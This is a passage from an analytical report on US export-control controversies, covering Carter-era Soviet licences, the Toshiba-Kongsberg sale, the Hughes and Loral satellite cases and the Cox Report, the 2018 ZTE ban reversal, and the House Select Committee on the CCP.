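Jimmy Carter refused some exports that might have caused him political trouble. In 1977 his administration avoided a fight with Congress by turning down an application from Control Data, a Minnesota manufacturer, to sell the Soviet Union its powerful Cyber 76 computer. The Soviets said they wanted it for weather forecasting, but members of Congress objected that it could also be used for weapons research.

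In 1978 Carter approved a sale that drew opposition at home. Dresser Industries of Texas wanted to build a plant worth about 144 million dollars to make drill bits for the Soviet oil industry. Carter had just tightened controls on oil and gas equipment to protest against trials of Soviet dissidents, but his administration licensed the last sensitive part of the Dresser project in August. Jackson and other critics protested, and a panel led by Bucy advised against the sale because it would transfer an entire manufacturing process. Critics also warned that the plant's tungsten-carbide technology might help the Soviets make armour-piercing shells. Carter reviewed the decision and let it stand in September.

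The Office of Technology Assessment thought the Soviets were unlikely to divert such machinery to weapons, because their oil industry badly needed drill bits. That answered the fear of diversion, but not Bucy's objection to teaching the Soviets the process or the separate argument that Carter was giving up a means of pressure on Moscow.

On 4 January 1980, days after the invasion of Afghanistan, Carter suspended high-technology licences for the Soviet bloc. Officials then re-examined three licences from 1978 for technical data on protective metal coatings, which the Soviets could use in military jet engines. The Defense Department had first opposed all three and then compromised. The government revoked the licences based on what GAO called essentially the same information used to approve them. The company holding them had already transferred all the data.

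Restricting trade with the Soviet Union also caused a domestic backlash. Carter's restrictions on grain sales angered farmers. Reagan, who had campaigned against the grain embargo, lifted it in April 1981 while taking a harder line on technology.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

By the early 1980s, officials were also worried about sales that broke the rules. The Congressional Research Service (1982) circulated CIA findings that the Soviet Union had very successfully combined legal and illegal purchases of Western technology. The best-known illegal purchase involved companies from two American allies, Japan and Norway.

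King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) traces the deal to a Soviet trade organisation linked to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. Toshiba Machine, just over half owned by the Toshiba Corporation, supplied four giant milling machines for 17.4 million dollars in 1981 and four smaller ones for 10.7 million in 1983. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied computer controls. The machines cut submarine propellers at a shipyard in Leningrad. COCOM banned the sale of machine tools that could move in three or more independent directions. The large Toshiba machines could move in nine, but the company told the Japanese government that they could move in two.

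This was smuggling, which no American leader had approved, but when the press reported it in early 1987, Congress reacted more fiercely than it had to the grinders or the trucks. House members smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban most imports from Toshiba, which would have cost the company up to 4 billion dollars a year in sales, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

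The Defense Department claimed that the machines had made Soviet submarines much quieter. This is plausible, because a rough or badly shaped propeller creates noisy bubbles in the water, and more accurate milling reduces them. Some accounts claimed that the submarines were twenty times quieter. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy varied so widely, from $1 billion to $100 billion, that they can have been little more than guesses. No public measurement separates the effect of the propellers from that of other improvements.

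The timing suggests that the Toshiba machines did not start the quieting of Soviet submarines. Only two of the large machines were in place by December 1983, and the smaller ones were running by late 1984. The Victor III submarines, which entered service in the late 1970s, were already quieter than earlier Soviet types. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, had been selling secrets to the Soviets since the late 1960s, and from him they had learned how easily the Americans could track their submarines. *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Norwegian investigators had found illegal sales by other Western companies too. The machines probably helped make later propellers quieter and easier to produce, but nobody outside the two navies can say by how much.

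Accounts differ on whether submarine noise led to the discovery of the sale. In one, the Defense Department noticed that the submarines were quieter and traced the change to the machines. In another, an employee of the Japanese trading company that arranged the sale tried to blackmail the participants and then informed COCOM.

Several groups in Washington had reasons to exploit the Toshiba affair. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), by a CIA officer, recalls that many Defense officials leaked intelligence to argue for more spending on submarines, and that some in Congress used the scandal to feed resentment over the trade deficit with Japan. *Multinational Monitor* (1987) reported that the scandal had set back people who wanted looser export controls.

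Reagan, who had offered to share missile-defence technology with Moscow, opposed the sanctions. His administration argued that they would offend Japan and that strengthening COCOM with the allies' help would be better. Japan had already banned Toshiba Machine for a year from exporting to communist countries, and Norway had closed Kongsberg's trading company. Toshiba's lawyers and lobbyists insisted that the parent corporation had known nothing about the sales.

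By August 1987 the issue seemed to be fading. Then the CIA told the White House about strong but inconclusive evidence that the parent corporation had itself supplied microelectronics technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. A senior White House official thought Congress was losing interest and played down its requests for briefings. The CIA gave both sides the same briefing, and each side leaked the parts that suited it.

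Congress passed the sanctions as part of a large trade bill that Reagan signed in August 1988. They were much milder than the Senate's original ban. For three years, the United States banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company and barred both parent companies from most federal contracts. Toshiba could still sell televisions and computers to American consumers.

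## American satellites on Chinese rockets and the Cox Report, 1995–2013

In September 1988, a month after signing the sanctions on Toshiba, President Ronald Reagan decided to let China launch American-built satellites. At the time, Washington saw China as a partner against Moscow, and the rockets were only supposed to carry the satellites into orbit. Ten years later, members of Congress accused two American satellite makers of helping China improve its nuclear missiles. Congress then passed a law that made it harder to export satellites to friendly countries as well as to China.

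### Why American companies used Chinese rockets

In the early 1980s the US government planned to launch nearly all its satellites on the space shuttle, so rocket makers began closing their production lines. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, there were too few American rockets to meet demand. *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a critique published at Stanford University, put the price of an American launch at two to four times that of a Chinese or Russian one. Some American-made satellites belonged to Asian consortia whose investors wanted them launched on Chinese rockets.

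According to The Space Review's *A short history of export control policy*, Reagan's agreement with China allowed nine launches through 1994. After Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Congress suspended satellite exports to China unless the president declared them in the national interest. The Congressional Research Service's *China* records 13 such waivers, which Presidents George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton issued for 20 satellite projects.

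China's Long March rockets shared much of their technology with its intercontinental missiles. The CIA compared the two in 11 categories of technology and found six the same, four similar and one, the warhead, unique to missiles. Under a safeguards agreement, the Americans kept control of each satellite while it was in China, and China promised not to seek unauthorised information. As long as launches succeeded, the satellite's maker had little reason to discuss the rocket's design.

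### What the engineers told China

When a launch fails, engineers look for the cause in the telemetry, the measurements the rocket transmits during flight. They simulate each possible fault and reject any that would have produced different measurements. The same method can find faults in a missile, so learning it may help a country more than being told which part broke.

On 26 January 1995 a Long March rocket exploded while carrying Apstar-2, a satellite made by Hughes, an American electronics company. Hughes had lost another satellite in much the same way in 1992. The Chinese denied afterwards that their rocket was at fault, and only added rivets to the fairing, the nose cone that protects the satellite. After the 1995 explosion, Hughes concluded more firmly that the fairing was too weak for strong winter winds at high altitude.

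According to a later Defense Department assessment, Hughes worked closely with Chinese engineers on the investigation from February to August 1995. Hughes pointed out serious flaws in how they calculated air pressure on the fairing and showed them how to improve their coupled loads analysis, which calculates how the rocket and its cargo affect each other's vibrations. William Reinsch, a Commerce Department official, told Congress instead that Hughes had done its analysis without the Chinese launch company. He acknowledged that a single Commerce licensing officer had cleared the Hughes report for release to China without consulting the State or Defense Departments.

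The Defense Department thought the exchanges might have helped Chinese missiles but had probably not changed the military balance. The congressional committee that later investigated thought China was unlikely to use such an elaborate fairing on a missile. But China could apply the lesson in calculating loads more widely.

The second case began on 15 February 1996, when a rocket carrying the Loral-built satellite Intelsat-708 tilted during take-off and flew into a hillside village. The explosion killed or injured more than a hundred people, according to Lamb's *Satellites, Security, and Scandal* (2005). Chinese engineers blamed a fault in the inertial measurement unit, the part of the guidance system that senses the rocket's motion.

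Insurers would not accept this explanation without an outside opinion, so a Loral engineer chaired a review committee that included experts from Hughes and European companies. Four Chinese engineers attended its first meeting, in California, and 22 attended the second, in Beijing. On 10 May the committee's secretary, also from Loral, faxed a preliminary report to China before the State Department had reviewed it. Loral then told the U.S. government what had happened.

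Chinese engineers had traced the fault to the unit's inner frame. The committee replied that this did not fit all the telemetry and suggested other causes, including a fault in the follow-up frame. About ten days after receiving the committee's report, the engineers began investigating the follow-up frame, which they had earlier dismissed. In October they confirmed that it had failed. Loral's 1998 claim that the review had agreed with the Chinese findings is hard to reconcile with this sequence.

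US government reviewers concluded in July 1998 that the committee might have helped China find the true fault sooner. They worried most that China had seen Western diagnostic methods, which could make all its rockets and missiles more reliable. China reported 27 successful launches in a row from October 1996 to the end of 2002. The American advice may have contributed, but Chinese managers had also tightened testing and quality control after their run of failures.

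### How the launches became a scandal

Before 1992 the State Department licensed all satellite exports as munitions. George H. W. Bush's administration moved licensing of some communications satellites to the Commerce Department, which weighed trade as well as security. State wanted to keep the rest, but in March 1996 Clinton ordered their transfer, which took effect that autumn.

Both incidents came before this decision took effect, though critics later blamed it for the help given to China. Loral's engineers met the Chinese in April and May 1996, when Loral still needed the State Department's permission. Commerce's handling of the Hughes report was better evidence for the critics, because one official there had approved the report alone. But Commerce had issued the underlying licence in February 1994, two years before Clinton's order. Bush had signed the waivers for the Apstar and Intelsat-708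 projects in 1992.

Clinton was more directly responsible for a waiver in February 1998 for Chinasat-8, a satellite Loral was selling to China for $200 million. A classified Defense Department study had concluded in May 1997 that Loral and Hughes had harmed national security, and the Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation that September. Six days before Clinton signed the waiver, his national security adviser, Samuel Berger, told him in a memorandum that the Justice Department feared a waiver could seriously damage any prosecution of Loral.

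Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, had been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996. When *The New York Times* reported on the investigation and the waiver in April 1998, opponents could present a technical licensing decision as a favour to a donor.

The evidence for corruption was weak. The Justice Department's campaign finance task force reportedly found no sign that Schwartz had improperly influenced Clinton. Its chief, Charles LaBella, wrote that the matter probably did not merit any investigation. He still recommended an independent prosecutor because the allegations involved the president, but Attorney General Janet Reno refused. Clinton had also approved many similar waivers for several manufacturers. But he signed this one despite the Justice Department's warning, which made the suspicion hard to dispel.

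The House reacted quickly, voting on 20 May 1998 by 364 to 54 to ban satellite exports to China and by 414 to 7 to bar Americans from taking part in investigations of Chinese launch failures. In June it voted 409 to 10 to create a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican. Most House Democrats supported these measures, so Clinton could not rely on his own party to defend the policy.

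### What the Cox Committee found

The committee had five Republican and four Democratic members. It began with the satellite launches but also examined exports of computers and machine tools. In October 1998 it turned to suspected Chinese espionage at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. All nine members approved a classified report on 30 December. After months of argument with the White House over what could be published, an edited version appeared on 25 May 1999.

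The Cox Report concluded that China had been trying to acquire American military technology for at least twenty years and had damaged American security. It found that Hughes and Loral had given China missile design information without the required licences and that this had made Chinese rockets more reliable. It also judged that China could adapt the guidance system reviewed in 1996 for a planned road-mobile missile.

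In its more dramatic findings, on espionage, the committee said that China had stolen design information on every thermonuclear warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles. It judged that China could have as many as 1,000 warheads on intercontinental missiles by 2015 if it aggressively developed missiles carrying several warheads each. Independent estimates for that year put China's whole stockpile at about 260.

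The espionage investigation shifted attention from the sharing of technology to its theft, which a president can do little to stop by refusing satellite licences. Norm Dicks, the committee's senior Democrat, expected the report's main lesson to be that American counterintelligence had failed at the laboratories for twenty years, including under Republican presidents.

The Cox Report rejected some early accusations. Critics had said that Motorola helped China design a device that could release two satellites from one rocket and might be adapted for warheads. The committee found that China had designed it without Motorola's help. It also thought that American encryption boards missing from the 1996 crash had most likely been destroyed.

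The committee did not investigate political donations. Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, complained about this in *Cox Report Falls Short* (1999). The committee would probably have lost its Democratic votes if it had looked into Clinton's fundraising, and the unanimous vote gave its conclusions much of their authority.

### The Stanford critique and the reply

Johnston and colleagues published their critique in December 1999, with separate chapters on Chinese politics, nuclear weapons, scientific exchanges and missiles. They argued that the committee repeatedly treated the worst possibility as established fact.

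Alastair Iain Johnston, a specialist on Chinese foreign policy, disputed the committee's claim that China's civilian economy existed mainly to support its armed forces. The committee had based this claim on a slogan called the "Sixteen Character policy". According to Johnston, the policy concerned indebted arms factories that were starting to make civilian goods. The enterprises it covered employed only about 7 per cent of workers in state industry.

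The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky argued that the committee had traced no Chinese weapon to a stolen American design. Its main evidence about the W-88, an advanced submarine warhead, was a Chinese document supplied by an agent whose origins and sponsors were unclear. His separate article *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* objected that the committee had listed losses from scientific contact with China without weighing them against the benefits. One exchange between American and Chinese weapons laboratories had covered securing nuclear material and checking compliance with arms-control treaties. China suspended much of this work after the committee's conclusions became public.

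Lewis Franklin, a retired missile intelligence expert, wrote the chapter on satellites. The committee had called the companies' conduct illegal while the Justice Department was still investigating. It also admitted that it had found no witness to any transfer of controlled technology at the launch sites, but said a transfer might have happened anyway. Franklin doubted that a guidance unit built for a space rocket would suit a road-mobile missile, which has to withstand rougher handling and faster acceleration.

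Franklin conceded that China could benefit from watching Western engineers reject any explanation that did not match the data. This was close to the government reviewers' main concern. The two sides disagreed less about what the engineers had taught than about how much it helped China's missiles and whether the committee had proved that it did.

The critics had some professional ties to the subject. Franklin had been a vice president at the aerospace company TRW, and Michael May, who edited the critique, had directed one of the weapons laboratories. The critics also acknowledged that some of the supporting evidence might still be classified.

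Cox insisted that the committee had reported only facts. His office published a rebuttal by Nicholas Rostow, *The "Panofsky" Critique and the Cox Committee Report* (listed in Project on Defense Alternatives' *The Cox Report*). Some Democrats who had approved the report were more cautious. Dicks called its approach "worst-case", and John Spratt wrote an article urging readers to keep its facts in perspective.

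In 2003 Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, expressed regret for not obtaining licences and acknowledged that helping a launch operator could assist missile development. Their statements strengthened the committee's case that the companies had needed licences and that their help could have posed a risk, but did not show that any Chinese missile had improved.

The Senate Intelligence Committee reached a more careful conclusion in May 1999, by 16 votes to 1. It found no evidence of American technology in the missiles China had already deployed, and thought that help from other countries had probably mattered more. But it concluded that information from the launches would enable China to improve its missiles.

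### The 1999 satellite rule

Congress changed the law before the Cox Committee finished its work. House and Senate negotiators put new satellite rules in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 1999, which Clinton signed in October 1998. They dropped the House's ban on exports to China but returned all satellite licensing to the State Department from 15 March 1999.

Before an export to China, the president now had to certify to Congress that it would not hurt the American launch industry or measurably improve Chinese missiles or rockets. Companies needed a separate licence to take part in any investigation of a failed launch. They also had to pay for the Defense Department to monitor their work.

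Clinton objected to the change, and Berger reportedly urged a veto. Lamb argues that the impeachment proceedings over Clinton's conduct in the Monica Lewinsky affair made resistance politically impossible. Arms Control Today's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department* emphasises that the negotiators had weakened the House's terms. Both factors probably mattered. Since the final text contained no ban, Clinton would have had to reject an entire defence bill over the question of which department issued the licences.

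Lamb also notes that several groups wanted the same result for different reasons. Opponents of closer relations with China wanted fewer exports, State Department officials wanted their authority back, and Republicans wanted to attack Clinton. The satellite makers had less influence, partly because their parent companies depended on defence contracts and were reluctant to fight the government.

The State Department applied the licensing rules broadly. Congress had exempted close allies from some of the new requirements, but exporters still needed State Department licences to send satellites and many components to France or Canada. The rules also covered university research satellites. Stanford withdrew from one international project, and the University of California, Berkeley, began registering as a munitions contractor.

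### Penalties, lost sales and market share

The Justice Department brought no charges against Loral or Hughes. Both reached civil settlements with the State Department, as did Lockheed Martin in a separate case.

| Company | Settled | Conduct at issue | Penalty | Part paid to the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | June 2000 | Assessing a Chinese motor that moves satellites into their final orbit | $13 million | $8 million |
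| Loral | January 2002 | The 1996 failure review | $20 million | $14 million |
| Hughes and Boeing | March 2003 | The 1995 and 1996 failure reviews and other projects | $32 million | $20 million |

The companies spent the rest on complying with export controls. Lockheed Martin had sent out ten complete copies of its report before the Defense Department blacked out all but five pages.

Lost contracts may have cost more. In February 1999 the US government refused to let Hughes export a $450 million satellite system, fearing that the Chinese military would use it. Loral never received permission to deliver Chinasat-8. From September 2001, sanctions over Chinese missile sales effectively blocked satellite exports to China, regardless of the licensing rules.

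The cost to the wider industry is harder to establish. In 2001 the Satellite Industry Association said that the American share of orders for large communications satellites had fallen from 76 per cent (19 orders) in 1997 to 45 per cent (13 orders) in 2000, and blamed the State Department's controls. These figures imply that orders for European satellites rose from about six to sixteen, so a shrinking market does not explain the American loss.

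But 1997 was an unusually good year for American manufacturers, and the new rule did not take effect until 1999. European companies also had favourable exchange rates and government support. GAO found in 2001 that licences took about as long at the State Department as at Commerce. The rule probably drove some customers away, but the association's figures cannot show how many. After 2000 the whole market weakened, and commercial launches worldwide fell from 35 to 16 in one year.

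### Why Congress relaxed the rule but kept it for China

In 2001 Representatives Howard Berman and Dana Rohrabacher proposed returning satellite licensing to the Commerce Department, except for satellites to be launched in China. One House committee approved the plan, another removed it from the bill, and the full House never voted on it.

Over the next decade, restrictions on sales to allies became harder to defend. European manufacturers began offering satellites without American parts, which they could sell without an American licence. In 2005 China launched one made by the French company Alcatel. American suppliers were therefore losing business because of the rule, while China could still get some modern satellites.

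In 2012 the Defense and State Departments reported that most communications satellites could return to the Commerce Department's export controls without harming national security. President Barack Obama signed the NDAA for fiscal 2013 in January 2013. It allowed the move but kept the ban on exporting satellites to China or launching them there.

Ending the restrictions on China would have had less benefit and more political risk than easing them for allies. American companies mainly wanted easier sales to friendly countries, and by then they had other ways to launch their satellites. China had destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 2007, and in 2011 Congress had restricted NASA's cooperation with Beijing through the Wolf Amendment. Legislators who voted to let China launch American satellites again would have risked the same accusations as Clinton. Congress restored access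 for allies but not for the rival, as it had with nuclear weapons in 1958.

### Who paid for the backlash

Clinton lost control of satellite licensing and faced months of hearings, but there is little sign that voters turned against him. His approval rating stayed above 60 per cent for most of 1998, and Democrats gained five House seats that November. The Lewinsky affair dominated the news, so these results cannot show how voters would have judged the satellite exports alone. Still, they suggest that a popular president can keep his support despite a prominent accusation of helping a rival's missile programme.

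Loral and Hughes paid penalties and lost valuable Chinese contracts. They were partly responsible for this, since applying for a licence in 1996 might have prevented much of the trouble.

The new rules also applied to American companies and universities that had never worked with China, and much of the burden fell on them. China lost business too. It carried out four commercial launches in 1998 but none from 2000 to 2002, which reduced the opportunities for the kind of exchange that had alarmed Congress.

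## The ZTE export ban and its reversal, 2018

In 1998, a Republican Congress acted against a Democratic president when it took satellite licensing away from the Commerce Department. In 2018, Republicans controlled both the White House and Congress when President Donald Trump lifted a ban on selling American parts to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company. The Senate passed a bill that would have restored the ban, but House and Senate negotiators removed that provision after the White House lobbied against it.

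### What ZTE did

ZTE was China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment and the fourth-largest seller of smartphones in the United States. According to the Commerce Department's order in the Federal Register (2018), ZTE's legal department wrote a memorandum in 2011 on how to evade American export controls, and the chief executive approved it. The company later won Iranian contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars and fulfilled them with American equipment that it had no licence to send to Iran. It also illegally shipped equipment to North Korea.

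ZTE falsely told American investigators that it had stopped shipping to Iran in 2012. In early 2016 it set up a team of employees to destroy or alter the evidence, and made each of them sign a confidentiality agreement with a penalty of about $150,000. ZTE also deceived its outside lawyers, who unknowingly passed its false statements on to the government.

In March 2017 ZTE admitted 380 violations and accepted penalties of $1.19 billion. The government suspended $300 million of the penalties, along with a seven-year export ban, on condition that the company broke no more rules and told the truth.

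ZTE had said in two letters, one before the settlement and one after, that it had disciplined or would soon discipline 39 employees involved in the violations. In February 2018 the Commerce Department asked for details. ZTE then admitted that it had not sent the promised letters of reprimand, and that all but one of the employees had received their 2016 bonuses.

ZTE pleaded for time to investigate and asked why it would risk a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid writing some letters and cutting some bonuses. Commerce answered that ZTE had taken irrational risks throughout the affair, and on 15 April it imposed the ban, to last until March 2025. Five days later, ZTE (2018) protested that it had handed over more than 132,000 pages of documents and had spent more than $50 million on export compliance in 2017 alone.

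### Why the ban stopped production

The ban, called a denial order, barred ZTE from any transaction involving goods, software or technology subject to American export rules. Nobody could export these items to ZTE or service the ones it already had. The ban covered even common off-the-shelf components and commercial software, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Commerce Suspends Export Privileges of Chinese Telecom Giant ZTE* (2018).

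American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 per cent of the components in ZTE's products, including Qualcomm chips and Corning glass for its phones, according to the legal news site JD Supra. A phone cannot work without its processor, so the ban threatened far more than a quarter of production. In early May ZTE announced that its main operations had ceased.

Commerce had imposed the ban to punish ZTE's conduct, and had not found the parts themselves dangerous. ZTE had bought the same chips and glass until April, so lifting the ban would restore its suppliers but give it no new technology. The case is therefore a weaker example of technology sharing than the Soviet grinding machines or the Chinese satellite launches. It is more useful as a test of whether Congress can stop a president from doing a favour for a rival.

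### Trump's message and the June settlement

On 13 May Trump wrote on Twitter that he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, were working together to give ZTE "a way to get back into business, fast". He added that too many jobs in China had been lost and that he had instructed the Commerce Department to get it done. Law enforcement and intelligence officials had advised against this, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018). Trump also said he was rethinking the penalties as a personal favour to Xi.

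Trump had wider reasons to reverse the ban. China was demanding relief for ZTE in trade talks, and he wanted its help over North Korea's nuclear weapons. Jorge Guajardo, a former Mexican ambassador to China, said in a report carried by the trade journal AJOT that the ban had stirred anti-American feeling in China, and that Xi needed to show he was winning concessions before he could negotiate.

Commerce and ZTE signed a new settlement on 7 June. PBS's *Commerce Secretary* (2018) reported that ZTE had to replace its entire board and senior leadership, and let the American government choose a compliance team and place it inside the company. The other main terms were stricter versions of those in the first settlement.

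| | March 2017 settlement | June 2018 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty paid | $892 million | A further $1 billion |
| Penalty suspended | $300 million | $400 million, held in escrow at a US bank |
| Export ban suspended | 7 years | 10 years |
| Compliance audits required | 6 | 9 |

Commerce lifted the ban on 13 July, after ZTE had deposited the escrow money. The department's announcement, *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018), called the penalties the harshest ever imposed in such a case.

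The new settlement relied on the threat of another ban, but ZTE had little reason to fear a ten-year ban when the seven-year one had lasted less than three months. Brian Fleming, a former Justice Department lawyer quoted in Axios' *Behind Congress's cave on penalizing ZTE* (2018), also saw a problem for companies, because lawyers could no longer be sure that a settlement with the government would not be "blown up on Twitter".

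### What the senators objected to

Trump's reversal exposed him to an audience cost, for backing down from his own administration's punishment, and to a concession cost, for giving a rival something it badly wanted. Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican and a leading critic, made both complaints in the final Senate debate (Congressional Record, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019*, 2018). He said that the United States could not "make threats and back down" if it wanted to put steady pressure on China.

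But Rubio also said that the June penalties would have satisfied him if the breach of sanctions had been the only issue. If Samsung, Nokia or Ericsson had committed the same breach, he might even have thought the original ban went too far. He could not accept the survival of a company that might put spying equipment into American networks on Beijing's orders. So the broken threat mattered less to him than who benefited from it. Snyder and Borghard found much the same about public reactions to past crises, though one senator's speech is only a small piece of evidence.

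The fear of spying predated the dispute. In 2012 a House intelligence report had warned that ZTE and its larger Chinese competitor, Huawei, could not be trusted to be free of foreign-state influence. But Rubio's solution, a ban on sales to ZTE, would protect American networks only by ruining the company. A ban on buying ZTE's equipment would protect them without affecting its business elsewhere, which gave Congress an easy way to compromise.

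### The Cotton–Van Hollen amendment

Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, had already persuaded the Senate Banking Committee to limit the president's power to reduce penalties on Chinese telecommunications companies. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill, the NDAA, included his provision. After the June settlement, he and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, proposed a stronger version. Their five cosponsors included Rubio and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader.

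The amendment had three parts, according to the text in *Van Hollen Announces Bipartisan ZTE Amendment on Defense Bill*, published by the Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen.

1. If Trump had lifted the ban before the NDAA became law, it would come back into force automatically on the day he signed the bill.
2. He could then relax it only after certifying to Congress that ZTE had broken no American law for a year and was cooperating fully with any investigation, and after waiting another 30 days.
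3. Federal agencies could not buy ZTE or Huawei equipment, do business with companies that relied on it, or pay for it through grants and loans.

The first two parts would have kept the ban in place for some time, because ZTE had admitted making false statements only that March. On 11 June the Senate's managers added the amendment to a larger package of changes to the NDAA.

The Senate passed the whole bill on 18 June by 85 votes to 10, and ZTE's shares in Hong Kong fell 27 per cent in response to the threat. Zengerle and Stone (2018), in *Senate passes defense bill, battle looms with Trump over China's ZTE*, called the provision one of the Republican-led Senate's few departures from White House policy. The House had passed its own NDAA in May without restoring the ban. Its bill would only have stopped the Defense Department from dealing with companies that used ZTE or Huawei equipment.

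### How the ban came out of the bill

Two days after the vote, Trump met Republican members of Congress at the White House. Cotton attended, but Rubio was not invited and said with a grin that they probably knew he had made up his mind. John Cornyn, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, told Federal Times (2018) that Trump wanted them to respect the deal and not restrict him while he negotiated with China over matters such as North Korea. White House officials said they preferred the House's limits on government purchases.

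The meeting turned to immigration and the defence budget, and ended without an agreement on ZTE. But some senators were already open to a compromise. James Inhofe, the Oklahoma Republican who would lead the Senate's negotiators, said the provision "might change in conference", the talks in which the two houses agree on a single text. David Perdue, a Georgia Republican, had argued from the start that the provision interfered with the president's powers and his trade negotiations.

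The negotiators agreed on 19 July to drop the sales ban. They kept the restrictions on purchases, which became section 889 of the law, and applied them to the whole government and its contractors. Section 889 also covered some Chinese makers of video surveillance equipment. It was therefore much broader than the House's original provision, and the third part of the Cotton–Van Hollen amendment largely survived.

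The House approved the final bill by 359 votes to 54, and the Senate followed on 1 August by 87 to 10. Trump signed it on 13 August.

### Why a nearly united Senate lost

The vote of 85 to 10 made the Senate look more determined about ZTE than it may have been. Senators never voted on the ban separately, and a vote for the NDAA was also a vote for military pay, ships and aircraft. The ban had little effect on the totals, as eight of the ten senators who opposed the June bill, which restored the ban, also opposed the August bill, which did not. A majority might well have backed the ban in a separate vote, but nobody knows how large or firm that majority would have been.

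Attaching the ban to the NDAA was supposed to protect it from a veto. But after negotiators removed the ban, six of the amendment's seven sponsors, including Cotton, Van Hollen and Schumer, still voted for the bill. Rubio voted against it in August, his first vote against an NDAA in almost eight years in the Senate. In 2025 negotiators similarly dropped the GAIN AI Act, a measure aimed at Nvidia's chip sales to China, from that year's NDAA.

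Some members of Congress blamed the budget for the failure to restore the ban. ZTE had paid its $1 billion fine in June, and restoring the ban would have meant finding money to replace it. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat among the Senate's negotiators, said that the money could have come only from military programmes. Congressional sources cited in Foreign Policy's *Congress Caves to Trump in Fight Over China's ZTE* (2018) said that it would have come from accounts such as retirement and health benefits. One of them believed that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimate was real but suspected that Democrats had been "happy to use CBO as cover". That suspicion seems reasonable, because the fine was tiny compared with the $716 billion defence bill. Still, by collecting the fine before Congress had finished, the administration had given wavering members a respectable reason to back down.

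Party loyalty and the trade talks probably mattered more. House Republicans did not want to undercut a president of their own party during negotiations with China. Trump could also offer Congress a law it wanted, one strengthening the government's review of foreign investment for security risks. Rubio said that getting that law meant having to "cave" on ZTE. Senators who worried about Chinese technology could reasonably have preferred permanent new powers over investment to a ban on one company.

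Businesses favoured the same outcome. Van Hollen told the Senate that ZTE had spent $1.3 million on lobbying in the previous couple of months. Rubio said that Qualcomm, ZTE's largest chip supplier, had also opposed the ban, partly in the hope that China would approve Qualcomm's purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP. China did not approve the purchase, and Qualcomm gave it up within days of the decision to spare ZTE.

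By then the wider trade talks had broken down too. James Lewis, a former Commerce Department official, complained to Axios that the deal was "all quid but no quo". ZTE had accepted a fine and monitors, but Trump had no comparable concession from the Chinese government to show his critics.

### Did Trump pay a price?

No national pollster seems to have asked Americans about the ZTE decision, so the only guide to what voters thought is Trump's general approval rating, which hardly moved. The Harvard-Harris Poll (2018) put it at 44 per cent in April and 45 per cent in May. Rasmussen Reports had it at 50 per cent at the end of the week that began with his message about ZTE.

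These figures rule out a large fall in Trump's approval, but not a small one. The May Harvard-Harris survey covered 1,347 registered voters, and sampling error could hide a change of three or four points between two polls of that size. Trump had also just withdrawn from the nuclear agreement with Iran and opened an embassy in Jerusalem, and either could have offset any effect of ZTE. That autumn, Fortune (2018) reported a survey that put his approval at 46 per cent, but it came from a different pollster and its questions covered the trade dispute as a whole.

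Trump had made himself unusually easy to attack by talking about jobs in China. Schumer called Xi the winner and the American worker the loser. In the experiment by Evers and colleagues, even Democrats accepted a retreat when Trump said that it served American interests. He gave no such reason in his message about ZTE, so skilful framing cannot explain why his approval held up.

Trump's tariffs may have limited the backlash by making it hard to call him soft on China in general. Rubio himself described ZTE as the "one glaring exception" to an otherwise tough policy. This would fit the finding that hawks face less backlash when they make concessions, but a simpler explanation would be that few voters knew or cared about the company. Without a poll on the decision itself, nobody can distinguish between these explanations.

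## The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party and AI, 2023–2026

Since January 2023 the House of Representatives has had a committee that works full time on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), including in AI, whereas the senators who opposed Trump's 2018 deal with ZTE had to organise after he announced it. The committee cannot pass laws, but its staff can look for deals and partnerships that the press has missed, and its members can publicly question the people responsible.

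In the formula B > p × C, a committee like this mainly raises p, the chance of a backlash. Suppose a leader values a deal at 5 points of approval and would lose 15 points in a backlash. At a 20 per cent chance of a backlash, the expected loss is 3 points and the leader goes ahead. If the committee's scrutiny raises the chance to 40 per cent, the expected loss is 6 points and the leader drops the deal, even though voters feel no more strongly about China than before. A university or company makes a similar calculation, often with less to gain from any one project.

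### A committee that cannot report bills

The House created the committee on 10 January 2023 by 365 votes to 65. VOA's *Moolenaar urges next Congress to continue bipartisan China committee* (2026) reports that 146 Democrats and every Republican present voted in favour, so all 65 opponents were Democrats. Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican who became its first chairman, told the House that the CCP was an even greater test than the Soviet Union had been in 1946 (Gallagher (2023), in *Select Committee on the Strategic Competition*).

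The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 11* (2023) established the committee to investigate the CCP's economic, technological and security progress and recommend policies. The committee cannot act on bills, but it otherwise has the powers of a standing (permanent) committee, including the power to subpoena testimony and documents. Under the House Select Committee on China's *Rules of the Select Committee*, the chairman can issue a subpoena alone. He often does not need to. In November 2026, for example, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's ousted chief executive, agreed to an interview, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026).

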